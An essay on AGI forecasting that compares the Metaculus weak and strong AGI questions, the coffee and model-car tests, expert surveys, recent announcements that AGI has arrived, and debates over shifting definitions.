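### Two questions on Metaculus

Two questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, have become standard references on AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) uses four tasks that a typical college-educated person was supposed to find easy. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder standard, because its tasks only had to be ones that at least some humans could do.

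| | Weak question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of understanding sentences | At least 90% on average across a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects |
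| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems solved with a single answer to each |
| Game or robotics | All 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | A 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, assembled from instructions |

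One "unified" system has to meet all four criteria, which is meant to rule out a bundle of specialized programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its exam answers or report its progress while it builds the car, according to wording in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* that was copied from the stronger question.

The car test resembles the flat-pack furniture test, but with smaller parts. The robot must work autonomously, so teleoperation is not allowed. Although the criterion requires "general robotic capabilities," a single demonstration is enough. A company could pass by training a robot on this one kit and filming one success after 49 failures.

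Some of the other criteria are outdated. One limits how many SAT exams a system may have in its training data, and a language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, which is too many. Claude could therefore fail this test of high school mathematics even if it could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the dates say about physical skill

The table shows how the median forecasts have moved. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of having happened.

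| Date of forecast | Weak question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (weak), February 2025 (stronger) | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 years |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Earlier changes were larger. According to The Decoder, the median forecast for weak AGI was 2050 in early 2020, and it later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The date then began to move later. In December 2024 forecasters on Metaculus expected weak AGI to be two years away, and 18 months later they still expected it to be two years away.

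Both medians have since moved earlier, the one for the stronger question by more than two years, but the uncertainty remains large. In the latest Metaculus figures, the middle half of the forecast for the stronger question runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

Besides the robot task, the stronger question has a harder Turing test, a harder exam and a programming test, and it drops the video game. The gap of about three years therefore isn't necessarily the extra time that robots need. If forecasters expected a robot to build the car in 2028 but no AI system to pass the two-hour Turing test until 2030, removing the car would hardly change the date.

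The stronger question does put a limit on the forecast for the car. A system can't meet all four criteria before it meets each of them, so for any date $d$,

$$P(\text{all four criteria met by } d) \le P(\text{car built by } d)$$

If forecasters give the left side a 50% chance by November 2030, their median date for the car alone should be November 2030 or earlier. This assumes that the question resolves on a real demonstration, but Manifold's copy of the rules also allows a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

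Another forecast suggests that in 2025 forecasters saw obstacles besides the model car. That October, forecasters on Metaculus (2024) expected a "reliable and general household robot" in August 2032, about a year before they expected the stronger question to resolve. Such a robot seems harder to build than one that assembles a model car once. But only 53 people had forecast the household robot, compared with about 1,800 for the stronger question, so the difference in dates may only reflect disagreement between the two groups.

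Criteria that involve no physical task can also cause delay, as in the weak question. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the video game and the requirement for a unified system. To isolate the effect of physical skill, Metaculus could ask the same forecasters the stronger question with and without the car requirement.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the stronger question is both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI might do remote jobs or help with research before any robot could build the car. But the question doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea. Some traders also think it is too lenient. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's author wouldn't feel comfortable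 calling the system that passes an AGI, though it had only seven traders.

### Betting on the coffee test

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, where the price of a bet indicates how likely traders think an event is. Its question *Will a robot be created* is about whether a robot will pass the coffee test before 2029. In May 2026 the price implied a 73% chance, up from 56% six months earlier.

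To pass, the robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, recognize and operate the equipment, and make a "properly prepared cup of coffee" within 20 minutes. Unlike in Hall's protocol, it doesn't have to deal with a householder or carry the cup to another room. One success is enough. The word "autonomously" appears only in the condition about moving around the home, so a very literal reading might allow a remote operator to do other steps, such as grinding the beans. A commenter on Manifold wanted a stricter test, with several homes and a robot that could also use a French press or ask which method the householder preferred.

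There must also be a public report on the robot's design and performance, and coverage in a scientific journal or a relevant media outlet. Manifold's *Will a human be created* is a parody market on whether a *human* will pass before 2040, and traders put the chance at 76%. People make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens every day, but hardly anyone publishes a report about it. A robot could likewise do so in someone's home without counting under the market's rules.

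The prices are rough. The 2029 market had only 22 traders in May 2026. In April 2025, the price on Manifold implied an 80% chance of a pass before 2030. Three months later, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* implied a 71% chance by the end of 2030, even though that allowed an extra year. Traders may have become more pessimistic, but with so few of them, the prices may simply have been inconsistent.

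Precise wording doesn't remove these problems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria." A price of 73% is best read as a forecast that someone will announce a success that fits the rules, and is much weaker evidence that robots will be able to make coffee in the vast majority of homes.

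### Tests that most people would fail

In 2022 someone posted a list of 18 definitions of AGI online, most of them testable. The easiest required an AI to beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test it hadn't trained on. Others required it to win a court case against a human lawyer, write a bestselling book, win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or replace more than half of all jobs. The last, "Impossible AGI," was for people who would never accept any machine as AGI.

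Few of these definitions involved physical skill. One required the AI to drive a truck across the United States, and another was an early version of Barnett's criteria, which included the model car. A commenter suggested adding the coffee test, with a ban on robots that had a built-in coffee maker.

The list's author objected to nearly all the definitions because most people would fail them. Writing a bestseller or winning a mathematics medal or Nobel Prize therefore can't be necessary for human-level intelligence. Such achievements may still be evidence of it, because a test that few people pass can be even harder for a machine with narrow abilities.

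The Metaculus criteria have the same problem. The weak question's tasks were supposed to be easy for a typical graduate, but one of them requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three quarters of the students who take the test don't reach. For the stronger question's exam, "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates that specialists answering only in their own fields would average about 90%, and reports that online workers without special expertise scored about 35%. Probably no single person could reach the pass mark across all 57 subjects.

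Making coffee largely escapes this objection because most adults can do it, though the argument from disability still applies.

One reply is that AGI should be compared with humanity as a whole rather than any one person. It would then have to do whatever at least some humans can do, while superintelligence would go well beyond that. On this view, building the model car could be a fair requirement even though most people would give up on it.

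The reply is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "human-level," since no human would qualify. It also leaves open what should be compared with humanity. Another commenter suggested asking when computer systems *collectively* will be able to do everything that humans can do collectively. Separate machines for proving theorems and making coffee would then both count.

The definition based on half of all jobs led to a similar dispute. The list's author thought no human could meet it. A commenter answered that, if they understood every language, they could do more than half of human jobs with about three weeks of training, because so many people work as cashiers or on assembly lines. Someone else pointed out that this might be true if every worker's job is counted, but probably not if each occupation is counted once. Anyone who uses Nilsson's employment test would also have to choose between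 counting workers and counting occupations.

### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys reach more experts than forecasting questions do, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, including physical ones. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079.

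The answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep some jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines could do the work better. Respondents may also have thought of plumbers and nurses when asked about occupations, and of computer work when asked about tasks.

A different survey in 2025 had 475 respondents, mostly academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about how to build AGI, so respondents could agree on the answer and still disagree about whether an AGI must be able to do physical tasks such as making coffee.

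Other survey questions ask about specific achievements instead of using the term. A 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged its forecasts "just right" overall. For one of the milestones, the median respondent expected that by the early 2020s a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. That forecast looks too optimistic, since Figure's robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in 2026.

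Researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

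These are only two milestones, but they give reason to distrust any single date for AGI from the same experts. If their forecasts can be decades too late for proofs and several years too early for laundry, their date for "every task" combines errors in opposite directions.

In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same definition as the stronger Metaculus question. A year later, another group of successful forecasters with more interest in AI gave about 28% by 2030. Both groups used the same definition, so the difference came from the forecasters and from events in between, including the release of ChatGPT.

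### Announcements that AGI is here

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim by the end of the year to have developed AGI. Less than a year later, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA were both saying AGI was here. Neither named a test, so it is unclear whether they would require a robot to build a model car or make coffee. A general remark like Brockman's also wouldn't settle the stronger Metaculus question, which requires developers to state that their system can meet specific criteria.

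In November 2026, Carl Franzen wrote in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* that "the threshold has clearly been crossed." The article is about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress escapes human control or understanding, so his statement isn't quite a claim about AGI. Its main examples are the Riemann hypothesis, proofs about computational complexity, proposed theories in physics, and conjectures in combinatorics, some of which a 16-year-old solved with an AI system run from a laptop. None of these required a machine to handle physical objects. Franzen acknowledged that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

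The critics don't rely much on physical skill either. Gary Marcus mentioned robotics only as one of several fields without a tool like Lean. Kai Williams's example of a remaining difficulty was planning a wedding, which is mostly desk work.

Physical skill therefore seems to matter less in public arguments about whether AGI has arrived than it does in the stronger Metaculus question. People may have concluded that AGI doesn't need a body, or they may just have been responding to the news that fall, when AI companies were announcing impressive proofs and robots still made basic mistakes such as dropping towels.

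### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that skeptics abandon each test as soon as a machine passes it.

Researchers can have a good reason to abandon a test. They used to call some problems "AI-complete," meaning at least as hard as the problem of AI in general. As Cohn explains, anyone who solved one such problem could use the solution to solve any other challenge in AI. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* observes that specialized systems later managed many tasks once described this way.

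In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Answering correctly seems to require knowledge of how objects fit inside one another. About 50 leading researchers met in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 to discuss replacing the Turing test, and Scientific American reports that they chose this challenge as one of the events in a new competition.

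The test's designers wanted it to be impossible to pass using only statistics from large collections of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that, at least on the existing questions, statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated. Researchers learned that a system could pass without the understanding they meant to test. They had underestimated the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass, so they were right to treat passing as weaker evidence of general intelligence.

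This defense works only if the system that passes is narrow. A pass by a program that can resolve pronouns but do nothing else shows that the test is weak. If the program can also draft contracts, write software and prove theorems, a skeptic needs another reason to dismiss its result, such as failure on a related task or evidence that it had seen the answers.

A skeptic who says that no machine without general intelligence could prove a famous theorem, and then calls a machine's proof "just symbol manipulation," hasn't justified the change of view. Every proof is symbol manipulation, including the ones that impressed the skeptic before. The skeptic would be more honest to admit that the original claim was wrong, or to point out something important that the machine still can't do.

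If people state their doubts about a test before a machine passes it, a later revision is harder to dismiss as an excuse, though the earlier doubts don't prove that the revision is justified. Traders who already think the stronger Metaculus question is too lenient may still not accept a machine as AGI after it builds the model Ferrari, and it would be unfair to accuse them of changing their minds. MIRI also said in 2013 that it expected to revise its preferred definition as AGI drew nearer.

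Criteria can also become easier to meet. The stronger Metaculus question once required at least 75% accuracy in every exam subject as well as 90% on average. By February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, it required only the 90% average. The change may have been fair, because the answer keys for some subjects contain many errors, which would cause a system to lose marks for correct answers. But it removed a check on breadth, since a system can now make up for a very weak subject with strong ones.

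The weak question also has a new title. It originally defined "an artificial general intelligence," and its web address still uses that phrase, but the title now says "weakly general AI." The question is still open in the latest forecasts, so no machine had met its criteria when the title changed. People seem to have concluded that chatting, taking an exam and playing a video game would not be enough for AGI, even before one system had done them all.
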